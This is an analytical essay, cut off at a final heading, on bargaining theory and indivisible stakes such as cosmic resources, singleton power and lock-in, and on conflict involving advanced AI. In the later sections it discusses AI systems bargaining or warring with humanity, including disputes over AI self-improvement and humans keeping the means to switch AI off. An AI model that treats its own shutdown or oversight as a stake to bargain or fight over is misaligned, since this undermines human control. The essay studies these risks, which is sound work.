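# Indivisible stakes and winner-take-all resources in conflict between advanced AI systems

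## What would AI systems fight over, and when is a stake indivisible?

In bargaining theory, an indivisible stake is something that the parties to a dispute cannot divide or will not accept in parts. A crown is the usual example, because only one of the princes who claim it can wear it. Fighting harms both sides, so two rational parties can normally find a division of land, money or power that leaves each better off than a war would. An indivisible stake seems to rule out such a settlement. Indivisible stakes have come up in research on advanced artificial intelligence because the largest prizes that AI might make attainable, such as lasting control of the world or possession of other star systems, at first seem to be ones that one party wins and all the others lose.

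Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China are approaching an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up the improvement of AI itself. Both believe that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other parties, and each puts its own chance at 50 per cent. Each now controls 10 units of resources. The winner would control 10,000 and the loser would fall to 1. While neither knows who will win, they could agree to take 5,000 each.

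The appeal of that deal depends on how much the two powers value extra resources. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bargaining Model of War* defines utility as the amount of satisfaction a party gets from an outcome. Expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. To a party that values every unit equally, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units on average, slightly more than the split. Forethought assumes instead that both powers care about orders of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 is as big a gain as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Such a party would accept a guaranteed 100 units in place of the gamble, and the deal offers fifty times that. Preferring a sure thing to a gamble with the same average is called risk aversion. It is the only reason to prefer the deal in this example, which leaves out any damage from fighting. On Forethought's figures, even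 a power with a 90 per cent chance of winning would do better to take half.

All this takes for granted that the 10,000 units come in pieces, and that each side would get to keep its pieces.

### The prizes and the parties

The 10,000 units stand for several prizes at once. The broadest is control of the future, the power to decide, over the very long run, which institutions exist, which projects go ahead and who has a say in them. A decisive strategic advantage matters mostly as a way of getting that control.

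A narrower prize is the position of sole dominant power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton" for a world with one such power. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. The term covers much more than dictatorship. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that had spread everywhere and that its followers enforced on one another. A singleton may have one member or many, and people and machines inside it could pursue separate aims, as people do in a liberal state. Bostrom thought that life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that it might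 then last for ever.

Lock-in is a state in which one set of values or institutions stays entrenched for a very long time, perhaps permanently. In the past, death limited lock-in because rulers' heirs wanted other things. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how that limit could disappear if people live indefinitely, pass their values to each new generation without error, or edit their own minds. A zealot, for example, could choose to be unshakeably certain of a religion. Estimates of how much will be locked in this way, and how soon, are guesswork. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives a personal estimate that the variance in the value of the future (roughly, how much possible futures differ in how good they are) will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI seizing power.

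AI systems could also fight over cosmic resources, meaning the matter and energy of the solar system, the galaxy and every other galaxy that can still be reached from here. The Milky Way contains around 10¹¹ stars, according to *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales* (2012). Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away, and no spacecraft can travel faster than light. Within that distance, Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, counts about 20 billion galaxies, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars in total. These are less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe. *A Map of the Universe* separately estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, near the bottom of Ord's range.

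These numbers are upper limits. Ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light would reach only a thousandth as much matter, and about 98 per cent of all matter is either dark matter or thin plasma between the galaxies, which may be useless. The limits also depend on the standard model of cosmology, and Ord warns that they may not hold if the expansion of the universe is not accelerating. The prize would still be large, since the Sun alone gives off about thirty trillion times the 12 trillion watts that humanity controls.

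There is also little physical reason to hurry. Ord calculates that each year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the total. Two rivals would rush only because they feared each other, since they could negotiate over the galaxies for a century and lose almost none of them.

Forethought applies its reasoning to companies, coalitions and individuals as well as states. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* considers AI systems, or AI systems and people acting jointly, bargaining over such things as the resources of space. It argues that alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers want, would not remove the danger. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war even though both regarded it as a catastrophe. Two AI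 systems that faithfully served rival developers could inherit their rivalry. Humanity as a whole may also end up bargaining with a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers never intended. *Conflict*, a chapter in the textbook AI Safety Book, lists indivisible issues among the things that could push AI agents, or humans and AI agents, into conflict when they might have negotiated.

### Why a costly fight is a puzzle

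If any two of these parties, A and B, fight over a prize worth 1, A wins all of it with probability p, B wins all of it with probability 1 − p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of it whoever wins. If neither is averse to risk, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses this version of a model that political scientists know best from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995).

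Suppose A has a probability p = 0.6 of winning a war that would destroy a fraction d = 0.2 of the stake. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. A gains from any deal that gives it more than 0.48, and B gains from any deal that gives A less than 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. The shares for A between 0.48 and 0.68 form the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. The width of this range, 0.20, is the amount that fighting would destroy. Risk aversion on either side would widen the range.

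| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B | Who would rather fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 0.48 | 0.32 | |
| B gets everything | 0 | 1 | A |
| A gets 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | A |
| A gets 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| A gets 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Neither |
| A gets 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | B |
| A gets everything | 1 | 0 | B |

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Every settlement in the bargaining range is a Pareto improvement on war. The puzzle is why wars still happen when A and B can both see these settlements and would both gain from them.

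Now suppose that the prize must go whole to one side. A's share can then only be 0 or 1, which rules out the middle rows of the table. Neither of these fixed awards lies between 0.48 and 0.68, and whichever side got nothing would rather fight.

In this version of the model, making the war more destructive does not make either side prefer to give up the prize. If fighting destroyed nine tenths of the prize, it would still be worth 0.06 to A and 0.04 to B, and both figures are above zero. Damage to things other than the prize can change this. Fearon subtracts each side's losses separately, so fighting can be worth less than nothing. If B has a 0.4 chance of winning but expects to lose lives and cities that it values at 0.5, then war is worth −0.1 to B and it would rather hand over the whole prize. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that this was true of the Cuban crisis, because all-out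 nuclear war was so terrible that either side would probably have preferred complete surrender. Indivisibility is therefore most dangerous when the losses from fighting are small compared with what the winner gets. MIT OpenCourseWare puts the condition in the same terms, saying that war follows when the stake is indivisible and worth more than the bargaining range. If the stake were galaxies, a party that valued them in proportion to their number might regard almost any loss on Earth as small.

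Apart from divisibility, the picture assumes that A and B agree about p and that any deal they make will hold. If each were certain of victory, each would value fighting at 0.8, and no division of a prize worth 1, however fine, could satisfy both. The picture also covers only fixed awards. A and B could instead draw lots or compensate the loser with something else, which is why neither Fearon nor Powell accepts that indivisibility by itself accounts for many wars.

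### Four things that "indivisible" can mean

People who call a stake indivisible may have different obstacles in mind, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Strict physical indivisibility seems to be rare, and much of what looks like it is the result of custom. Fearon's example is the question of which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War. The two candidates could have reigned in alternate years, or three years for one and one for the other. Fearon supposes that nobody even proposed this, because it would have broken too many conventions to work domestically.

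A stake can be easy to divide into pieces that are of little use to those who want it. If a power wants to ensure that no rival can build a weapon that could destroy it, controlling half the world's laboratories does not give it half of what it wants. This is an all-or-nothing preference, which gives no value to any share below some threshold. The threshold can be less than the whole. Suppose that in the example above A has no use for less than three quarters of the prize. Winning a war would leave it with 0.8, so fighting is still worth 0.48 to A. But A now refuses any share under 0.75, and B refuses to let A have more than 0.68. No division is acceptable to both, even though the prize itself is easy to divide.

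In other cases both sides prefer a feasible split to fighting, but the split would not last. Suppose that A and B settle on 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B, and both know that A's chance of winning a war will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9. Fighting will then be worth 0.72 to A, so A will demand at least that much, leaving B with at most 0.28. Fighting today is worth 0.32 to B. If both care only about what they hold in the long run, B attacks now, even though both would have done better under the original split. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that is better for everyone than fighting fails because some party would later gain by breaking it. Sometimes the concession itself shifts the balance of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war.

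Finally, a party may have made the stake indivisible by what it has said or promised. Powell cites Goddard, who holds that whether a territory appears indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims to it while they bargain, and Hassner, who holds that people increasingly see a territory as indivisible as the dispute over it continues. An AI system could also make a stake indivisible through a built-in commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes systems committed to rejecting any offer that falls short of their own standard of fairness, which makes them harder to exploit. They might acquire this commitment in training, by imitating people who have it, or from overseers racing to be the first to commit. If A has bound itself to refuse anything under 0.75, B will find it no easier to deal with than if A truly had no use for less. But A's commitment was avoidable, and someone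 might have persuaded A not to make it.

### Where the four stakes seem to belong

Cosmic resources are easy to divide, because they are spread across billions of separate galaxies and rivals could agree on a border long before anyone set out. As a rough precedent, the essay *carving up the future* notes that Spain and Portugal took only fifteen months to partition the Americas by treaty, with no maps and only accounts of a single voyage to the Caribbean. It is less clear that the border would hold. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years the expansion of space will have cut off each cluster or small group of galaxies from all the others, making attacks between them impossible, but until then something else would have to protect the border.

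Physics also limits what it would mean for one party to win everything. A ship that left now and had to come back could go only half as far as one that never returned. The region within return range holds about 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. Ord points out that a civilisation spread over such distances would have to deal with outposts drifting from its original values. A sole owner of the reachable universe would have to divide it among distant agents, and could never hear back from most of them.

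The position of sole dominant power comes closest to being strictly indivisible, since by definition there is only one such position, but the definition does not limit how many parties can share it. A world republic in which A and B both held seats would also be a singleton, and its seats, votes and budgets could be divided. Bostrom also allows for many singletons in one universe if they are too far apart to affect one another, as Ord expects groups of galaxies to become. Only sole rule by A cannot be divided, and if A wants that, the first question is whether it wants it for its own sake or because it fears B.

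Lock-in is harder to classify. It doesn't require uniformity, since the permanent institution could be a constitution that lets different regions live by different values. It becomes indivisible when a party has an all-or-nothing preference, wanting its own values to hold everywhere and seeing little worth in having them hold in half the galaxies. The self-editing that Forethought describes would strengthen that preference. Someone who has removed every inclination to compromise from their own mind has also made the stake indivisible by commitment, perhaps irreversibly.

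Parties could divide control of the future by territory, subject or period, but the difficulty is making the division last. Two rivals cannot each hold a decisive strategic advantage over the other, so any arrangement has to keep both from getting one. Forethought doubts that mutual deterrence would be enough to do this, because the technologies one side would need to break away might be fairly easy to develop in secret. A party that is confident it could take nearly everything also has a strong selfish reason to stop sharing.

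## Can indivisibility alone make rational parties fight?

Political scientists have argued since the 1990s over whether indivisibility alone can cause war, mostly with thrones, holy places and homelands in mind. If it can, two parties could be honest, well informed and able to keep their word and still end up fighting over a prize that nobody can split. If it can't, something else must be keeping them from a deal, and they may be able to fix it.

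Fearon identified three logically sound reasons why rational states might fail to reach a settlement that both prefer to war. States may have private information about their strength or resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it, because a state that looks strong gets better terms. They may face a commitment problem. Or the issue may be indivisible, with only a few possible outcomes, none of which falls inside the bargaining range. He found indivisibility the least convincing of the three.

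### Side payments and the case of Chechnya

Fearon offered two possible examples of an indivisible issue, abortion in domestic politics and the Spanish throne, but neither fully persuaded him. Most disputes between states have many parts, so a state that loses on one point can gain on another. States can also pay each other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Where an issue really has only two outcomes, the parties could still draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts.

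Cuba also shows the limits of this argument, since the two countries went to war over the island that same year. Fearon accepted that leaders often fail to create such compromises, but he attributed this mainly to domestic politics. Rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries could trade provinces more easily than their successors, who faced nationalism. If he is right, anyone studying a supposedly indivisible issue should ask what prevents the leaders from dividing it.

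Toft (2001), in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, replied that appealing to side payments leaves unexplained why some parties accept them while others refuse, as Algerians, North Vietnamese, Bengalis, Palestinians and Chechens did. In her theory, war is likely when an ethnic minority demands independence for its territory and the state regards that territory as indivisible. A homeland is part of what makes the minority a people, so the minority will not trade it. The state may care little about the land itself, but it fears that letting one group secede would encourage others.

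Toft's main evidence is a comparison of two republics that both sought more independence from Russia after 1991. Tatarstan signed a treaty with Moscow in February 1994. Chechnya held out for full independence, and Russian troops went in that December. Toft traces the difference to where people lived. Tatars made up 48.5 per cent of Tatarstan's population and Russians 43.2 per cent, and about two thirds of all Tatars lived outside the republic. Their leaders bargained over taxes and oil and did not press for statehood. Chechens were about 715,000 of the roughly one million people in their homeland.

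Money doesn't seem to explain why Moscow fought to keep Chechnya. Moscow let Tatarstan sell half of its oil wealth, while Chechnya produced less than 1 per cent of Russia's industrial output and cost the state more than it brought in. Days before the full-scale war began, President Yeltsin asked parliament to consider the "domino effect" that a Chechen right to secede might have on other republics.

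Toft's statistics are less persuasive than the comparison. Across 237 ethnic groups, she found more violence where a group formed a concentrated majority in its region, and somewhat less where the region had valuable resources. But her model accounts for only 17 per cent of the variation in violence. Her closest measure of fear of precedent, whether the state contained three or more concentrated groups, had no statistically significant effect. Among the 59 internal conflicts she examined that ended between 1989 and 1996, those over territory were three times as likely to stop at a ceasefire or stalemate as to reach a victory or a lasting settlement. This suggests that territorial conflicts are hard to settle, but it doesn't show why.

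The Chechen case suggests that disagreement over sovereignty prevented a settlement, since Moscow was willing to share almost everything else with the Tatars. But a commitment problem might explain why sovereignty seemed indivisible. On Toft's account, Moscow feared what other republics would do next. If Moscow could have credibly committed to refusing all later demands, giving up Chechnya would have meant losing only one poor province.

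### A deal exists even when nobody can split the prize

Powell argued that indivisibility does not explain war even if a territory is physically impossible to divide. Part of his interest in indivisibility came from a weakness in explanations based on private information. After a few years of civil war, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do, yet some of these wars last for decades. Indivisibility seemed to explain why parties would fight even with no uncertainty left between them.

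He treats war as a destructive way of deciding who gets the territory, worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B, as in the model above. Suppose A and B instead agree to award the territory by a lottery with the same odds and no fighting. The lottery is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, so A gains pd and B gains (1 − p)d compared with war. These gains add up to d, the value war would have destroyed. In the earlier example, the lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while war is worth 0.48 and 0.32.

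Other odds would also work. A would accept any lottery that gave it more than a 0.48 chance, and B would accept any that gave A less than a 0.68 chance. The bargaining range is as wide as it was for a divisible prize, but it consists of chances instead of shares.

The argument also covers more complicated conflicts. Powell lets the parties settle their dispute through any process, such as a mix of offers, threats and battles. The argument depends only on each side's overall chance of winning the prize and the average share of it destroyed when that side wins. Suppose A has a 0.4 chance of a quick victory that destroys a tenth of the prize and a 0.2 chance of a slow one that destroys four tenths. B has a 0.4 chance of winning, always after a long war that destroys half. The conflict is then worth 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to B. A lottery with the same overall odds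 is worth more to both sides, 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B.

A coin toss can also prevent war between parties that like risk. Fearon had assumed that states don't prefer gambling, because those that do might reject every possible division. Suppose that A and B are evenly matched, that war would destroy a fifth of the prize, and that each values a share s at s². Half the prize is then worth 0.25 to each, while war is worth 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32. Each would need about 57 per cent of the prize to prefer peace, so no division can satisfy both. But a coin toss for the whole prize is worth 0.5 to each, so both would prefer it to war.

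The problem with a lottery is enforcing the result. Powell compares it to binding arbitration. Two parties to a contract dispute can save the cost of a trial by going to an arbitrator, and both gain if their chances of winning are about the same as in court. But if the loser can ignore the ruling or go to court anyway, they gain little from arbitration. States have no court above them to enforce a lottery's result, so the loser can still use its army to fight for the prize.

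| Stage | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| War without a lottery | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Lottery, before the draw, if both will accept the result | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A wins the draw and B accepts | 1 | 0 |
| A wins the draw and B attacks | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| B wins the draw and A accepts | 0 | 1 |
| B wins the draw and A attacks | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The side that loses the lottery can either accept nothing or fight a war that is worth something to it, so it attacks. Both sides expect this, so neither has a reason to hold the lottery. Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, and that rational states have two basic reasons to fight rather than the three Fearon listed.

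The proof is convincing, but indivisibility still matters. If the prize could be split, with 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B, neither side would have a reason to break the deal while the balance of power stayed the same, because attacking would leave A with 0.48 and B with 0.32. The split would hold without anyone having to keep a promise. A lottery cannot hold in this way, because one side always ends up with nothing. Powell's other commitment problems mostly come from large and rapid shifts in power, whereas this one arises even if power never shifts. So two parties that cannot bind themselves may fight over an indivisible prize when they would have shared a divisible one in peace. If they can bind themselves, indivisibility should no longer determine whether they fight.

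### What the proof takes for granted

The argument works only if fighting itself is bad by the parties' own values, whoever wins. It is enough for this to be true of one side, since that side can offer the other better odds than it would have in a fight. Fearon set aside states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) discusses similar exceptions for artificial general intelligences, AI systems with broadly human-level abilities or better. A spiteful agent wants to make another agent as badly off as possible. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival forever than accept any settlement except the one it prefers.

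Clifton and colleagues think pure cases of this are unlikely, but weaker ones also do harm. Suppose A gets satisfaction worth 0.1 from the damage war does to B. War is then worth 0.58 to A, and the range of acceptable odds shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.68. If the satisfaction is worth 0.2, the range disappears. AI systems might acquire such preferences if developers select the systems that do best relative to their opponents, since a system can raise its relative score by harming its opponents.

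A war can also bring benefits that a lottery would not. If Moscow was worried that other republics would also try to secede, fighting in Chechnya warned them that it would use force to stop them. If Moscow valued that warning highly enough, it would have preferred war to any lottery.

Powell also assumes that the parties agree about their chances of winning. Suppose A puts its own chance at p, B puts its own at r, and the two estimates add up to more than 1. If war would destroy a fraction d of the prize, A will want better than a p(1 − d) chance in any lottery, and B better than r(1 − d). Odds that suit both exist only if (p + r)(1 − d) is less than 1. When war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the estimates can therefore add up to almost 1.25. If A thinks it has a 0.7 chance and B thinks it has a 0.5 chance, they can still agree to give A odds of between 0.56 and 0.60. If both put their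 chances at 0.7, each demands more than 0.56, and no lottery can satisfy both. The more of the prize war would destroy, the more overconfident the parties can be and still agree on a lottery. If it would destroy more than half, even two parties that were each certain of victory would prefer a coin toss to war.

This kind of disagreement isn't unique to indivisible prizes, since it would also prevent parties from agreeing on how to split a divisible one. Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement means that at least one of them knows something the other doesn't. Telling each other what they know may not help, because each gains from seeming stronger than it is.

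Finally, the parties must be willing to let chance decide. Powell's model includes only who ends up with the prize and how much of it is left. A government whose public would forgive a defeat but not a lost coin toss would value a war and a coin toss differently, even at the same odds. Fearon's alternating kings would have met a similar difficulty. A party that considers a random draw worse than a war with the same odds has no reason to accept the lottery, even when someone could enforce the result.

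### Prizes that change hands only through war

There may also be no way to deliver the prize to the winner of a draw. *Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2013) describes a poor country, North, and a rich one, South, whose wealth comes from something it cannot hand over in peacetime. This might be the skill of its engineers, which North could use only by conquering South, or land that a taboo forbids South to give away. South can give North the goods it has now, but nobody would believe its promises of later payments.

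Suppose South has goods worth 10 and an asset worth 100, North has an even chance of winning both in a war, and war would cost each side 5. War is then worth 0.5 × 110 − 5 = 50 to each. The most South can offer is 10, so North attacks. A lottery would not help, because South could not deliver the asset if North won it. Baliga and Sjöström point out that war is Pareto efficient in this case. It wastes 10 in total, but no available alternative would leave both countries better off.

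This example limits Powell's claim that a better deal always exists. But if South could bind itself to pay North half of its present goods and half of everything the asset produced in future, each country would end up with 55. The war is efficient only because South cannot make that promise.

Baliga and Sjöström add that the result is similar when South could hand over the asset but not divide it, provided the asset is valuable enough. South would then rather fight than give up all of it. Powell's proof covers exactly this situation. Baliga and Sjöström consider only outright transfers, but an even draw for everything would again be worth 55 to each side, compared with 50 for war, so a trustworthy lottery would let both sides avoid war.

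### The cost of an armed peace

The argument so far has assumed that war destroys resources and peace uses none. But two parties that share a prize because each deters the other must keep paying for weapons, and Powell ends his article by adding that cost. Suppose they spend a quarter of their joint resources on deterrence every year, indefinitely, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth. Peace leaves them 75 per cent to share. After a war, the winner has 80 per cent and no longer needs to deter anyone. Since the two parties' expected gains from war add up to more than their gains from peace, at least one must prefer to fight, however they have divided the resources.

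His general condition for very patient states is that at least one will want to attack if war costs less than deterrence plus the disadvantage of being attacked. That disadvantage arises because a state planning to strike can arm for war while its rival is still armed only for peace. If surprise rearmament raised the attacker's chance of winning by 10 percentage points in the example, it would add 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to the gain from attacking. The model also treats war damage as permanent. If the winner could rebuild, war would be even more attractive, because its cost would end while the savings on weapons continued.

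President Eisenhower seems to have considered this argument seriously. In 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about what it would take to deter the Soviet Union once the Soviets had a large nuclear force. He thought the United States could deter them, but that paying to do so indefinitely would lead either to war or to some form of dictatorship. The government might then have to consider, he wrote, whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war "at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

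Powell counts this as a commitment problem too, but of a different type, because it doesn't require a shift in power. If two states could reliably promise not to attack each other, they wouldn't need the weapons. This also means that a divisible prize doesn't guarantee peace. A division that both sides would otherwise prefer to war can become worse than war once they include the cost of guarding their shares, especially if they expect to guard them for a very long time.

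### The debate in writing on AI conflict

Writers on AI have adopted this theory but don't always agree on which version to use. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity and have goals that conflict with humanity's. It concentrates on disagreement about who would win, shifts in power, and a lack of focal points, which are shared conventions, such as borders or the protection of civilians, that help enemies keep a war limited.

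His reasons for expecting disagreement are plausible. Nobody can convert scores on AI tests into chances of victory, there has never been a war of this kind to learn from, and many people may assume that humans are bound to win. In the example above, humans certain of victory would demand more than a 0.8 chance of winning any lottery. That would leave the AI systems with less than a 0.2 chance, which they would accept only if they put their own chance of winning a war below 0.25.

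Goldstein also discusses two disputes that look indivisible, over whether an AI system may improve itself and over whether humans may keep the means to switch it off. He sees no easy compromise on either, because any concession would strengthen one side in the next round of bargaining. That makes these disputes commitment problems.

Clifton and colleagues follow Powell in the main part of their essay, where they treat indivisibility as a commitment problem. Their example is two countries that want the same indivisible holy site. Drawing lots for it would be better than fighting, but the loser would have no reason to concede unless something bound it to the result. In an appendix, however, they list "indivisibility and inability to randomize" as a separate cause of conflict. The two positions are compatible because the appendix treats indivisibility as a separate cause only when randomising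 is impossible, a possibility that Powell's proof leaves out. The appendix relies on a 2010 theorem by Kalai and others about parties that have complete information, can make binding conditional promises and can draw lots together. Such parties can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. If they can make promises but cannot draw lots, an indivisible prize may still lead them to fight.

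The AI Safety Book stays closer to the 1995 list. It lists indivisibility separately from power shifts and information problems, on the grounds that parties who cannot split what they want cannot negotiate a settlement. That is too strong as a general statement, because they can negotiate a lottery. Whether the lottery will hold depends on whether anything binds the loser to the result.

Clifton and colleagues add another cause, miscoordination, which neither indivisibility nor weak promises can account for. Two parties may each commit to accepting only certain settlements before they know what the other has committed to, and then find that no settlement satisfies both. Fearon had raised a related possibility in correspondence with Powell, that states might fight simply because they had settled into a bad pattern of behaviour when a better one was available. Powell thought this a weak explanation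 unless someone could explain why states would end up in the bad pattern. Uncertainty about the other side's commitments is one possible reason. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* makes this problem central. It assumes that all commitments are credible and that nobody has private information, which removes both obstacles that Powell recognised, and then examines bargaining between programs that may be unconditionally committed to particular demands.

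If the obstacle is commitment, advanced AI systems may have an advantage over states. Clifton and colleagues suggest that such systems could let a rival inspect copies of themselves, or build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. Parties able to do this could make the result of a lottery binding. But AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can build such successors, and a party that takes the time to build one might fall dangerously behind. Some systems may also be too complex for anyone to verify. The ability to make credible promises also makes threats more credible, and two rivals could still bind themselves to incompatible demands.

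## How have people settled disputes over things they could not split?

A lottery for an indivisible prize leaves the loser with nothing, which gives the loser a reason to fight. People who could not split an island, an office or a church have mostly used other arrangements, which give each side something to lose by fighting. They have ruled it jointly, taken turns holding it, given one side ownership and others rights of use, or fixed who may do what in each part of a building. Some of these arrangements have lasted for centuries, but one lasted seven months.

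### Ruling together

A condominium is a territory over which two or more states jointly hold sovereignty, without dividing it into national zones. Few have existed, because governing one requires the states to keep cooperating. Samuels (2008), in *Condominium Arrangements in International Practice*, argues that negotiators should reconsider condominiums for boundary disputes, and that some critics have confused them with other kinds of joint control.

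Andorra is the longest-lasting case. In the thirteenth century the bishop of Urgell and the count of Foix disputed its valleys in the Pyrenees. According to *Els senyors d'Andorra, els coprínceps*, a short history from Andorra's parliament, the Consell General, they settled in 1278 on the initiative of King Pere II of Aragon, who wanted no more rebellions in his kingdom. The two lords agreed to share the valleys and collect tribute from the inhabitants in alternate years. alto.ad's *Historian* (2025), which reports the views of the historian Albert Villaró, adds that they administered justice jointly and that neither could use soldiers raised in Andorra against the other. A second agreement, in 1288, stopped either from building a castle there without the other's consent. These rules dealt with the problem Powell saw in the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the land is stronger in the next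 war, because they kept either lord from gaining a military advantage over the other by holding Andorra.

Villaró credits the arrangement's long life to parity between a bishop with papal backing and a powerful count. That can't be the whole explanation, because the parity disappeared. According to a University of Bern chronology, the count's rights later passed by marriage to the king of France, which left the bishop sharing Andorra with one of the strongest rulers in Europe. France twice interrupted joint rule. In 1793 the revolutionary government refused the Andorran tribute as feudal and gave up its share of the lordship, which Napoleon restored in 1806. According to Archontology's *Andorra*, the valleys were then annexed to French-occupied Catalonia in 1812, and French military authority collapsed in 1814. Joint rule resumed and continued until 1993, when a new constitution kept the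 bishop and the French president as joint heads of state but moved most power to elected Andorrans. The arrangement probably also lasted because the valleys were poor and seldom worth fighting over.

Britain and France jointly ruled the New Hebrides, in the South Pacific, as a condominium from 1906 to 1980. They shared very little beyond legal title to the islands. Each had its own police, schools, hospitals and prisons. A Joint Court heard cases that involved both sides, at first under a president appointed by the king of Spain. Foreign residents could choose which country's law applied to them, while the islanders were citizens of neither. No outside power enforced the arrangement. It lasted because the two governments were on good terms and neither wanted the islands enough to fight for them. It ended when the islands became independent as Vanuatu. At independence, the two powers could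 not agree on how to deal with a secession that French settlers supported on the largest island, and troops from Papua New Guinea put it down. Joint rule kept the peace between Britain and France, but it left the islanders with duplicated and often absent government for 74 years.

The town of Brčko, in northern Bosnia, was very valuable to those who claimed it because it lies in the narrow corridor connecting the two halves of Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of the country. The negotiators who ended the Bosnian War at Dayton in 1995 could not agree on who should have it and left the question to arbitration. In 1999 the tribunal decided that the whole municipality would belong to both Republika Srpska and the Bosniak-Croat Federation, and that neither would govern it. Brčko got its own government and police, under an American supervisor who could overrule them. The tribunal also kept the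 power to give the district to one side if the other seriously violated the award, so a party that tried to take all of it risked losing its share.

The supervisor suspended his work in 2012, but the tribunal remained. WUPR's *Rivers, Free Cities, And Condominiums* (2019), an essay in a student political review, concludes that a condominium needs either a convenient relationship between its owners or heavy international support. Brčko is its example of heavy support. It adds that outsiders are unlikely to give that much support except after something as dangerous as the Bosnian War.

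### Taking turns

France and Spain take turns controlling Pheasant Island, an uninhabited island about 200 metres long in the river between them. The two kingdoms negotiated the Peace of the Pyrenees there in 1659, and under later agreements Spain has charge of the island from February to July and France from August to January. Neither country has a use for the island that would make it want to stay, or could do anything there in six months to stop the other from coming back.

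Taking turns in political office is more demanding. Bosnia's presidency has three members, a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb, who rotate as chair every eight months. The chair has few extra powers, and a member who is outvoted can try to block a decision by declaring it destructive of a vital interest. From 1997 a foreign official, the High Representative, could also impose laws and dismiss politicians who obstructed the peace agreement. The rotation has survived decades of political deadlock, partly because so little depends on whose turn it is. But it excludes anyone outside the three groups, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights found that Bosnia was discriminating against two citizens, one Roma and one Jewish, whom its constitution barred from standing for the presidency.

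Israel has rotated an office with real power. After the 1984 election, neither Labour's alliance nor Likud could form a stable government alone. Shimon Peres of Labour became prime minister for about two years and then, in October 1986, handed over to Likud's Yitzhak Shamir as they had agreed. No court or foreign power forced him to, but Labour still needed partners to govern, and Peres stayed in the cabinet as foreign minister.

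In 2020 Benjamin Netanyahu and Benny Gantz tried to make a similar exchange more secure. Parliament wrote the rotation into Israel's Basic Law, and Gantz was due to take over automatically in November 2021. The coalition agreement also protected Gantz if Netanyahu called an early election, unless the government failed to pass a budget. No budget passed, parliament dissolved in December 2020, and Netanyahu stayed on as caretaker. He was on trial for corruption, which gave him an unusually strong reason to stay in office. Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid agreed to take turns under the same law in 2021. Their coalition also fell early, but Bennett handed over to Lapid in July 2022.

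The earlier bargaining model helps show when turn-taking will last. Suppose A and B take equal turns with a prize that is worth 1 to whoever keeps it forever, and a benefit one turn away is worth a fraction δ of the same benefit now. A has just finished its turn. If A hands over the prize, it will hold it every other turn, starting after B's turn, which is worth δ/(1 + δ) in total. If A refuses, the two fight a war for permanent possession, which is worth 0.48 to A on the earlier figures. A therefore hands over the prize only if δ is at least 0.923.

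If A discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, one-year turns meet this condition, because handing over is then worth 0.487. Two-year turns do not, because handing over is worth only 0.474. Short turns are therefore easier to keep than long ones. But the value of handing over, δ/(1 + δ), is always below one half. If holding the prize raises A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.65, war becomes worth 0.52 to A, and no system of equal turns will hold, however short they are.

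### Separating ownership from use

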